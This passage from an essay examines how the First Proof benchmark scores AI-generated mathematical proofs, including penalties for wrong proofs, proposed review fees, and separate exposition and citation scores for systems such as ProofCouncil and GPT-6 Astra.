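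These reactions are compatible, because the value of a result varies much more than the time needed to check it. A specialist might be willing to spend weeks checking a result about the zeros of the Riemann function. A correct answer to a question few people care about may be worth less than the day it takes to check, in which case, by the earlier formula, nobody should submit it.

First Proof's correctness score would not have discouraged such submissions, because every correct proof earns a point. It would also have allowed many wrong ones. Suppose OpenAI believed that each of the 216 unformalised main results had an 80% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong proof, each would earn 0.6 points on average, so OpenAI would maximise its expected score by submitting them all. About 43 would be wrong, and reviewing those alone would take around 460 hours, almost as long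 as First Proof's October meeting.

A fee equal to the cost of each review would deal with both problems. Mathematicians already give more recognition to important results than to minor ones, so they would only need to know what a review costs and would not have to adjust the penalty for the value of each result.

At $1,070 each, reviews of 216 results would cost about $230,000. That is little for a company that spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the fee might not reduce the number of papers much. Money from the fee could pay referees, but it couldn't quickly increase the number of specialists in a narrow field. The fee would deter unfunded researchers much more. First Proof raises the concern that the price of computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics, and a review fee would add to that barrier.

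Penalizing poor writing would put more of the burden on the systems that cause it. First Proof has a separate score for exposition, which can be negative. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten answers were correct, but about a third averaged below zero for exposition. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. None of these faults affects the number of problems solved, so a developer aiming for a high headline ranking has little reason to fix them.
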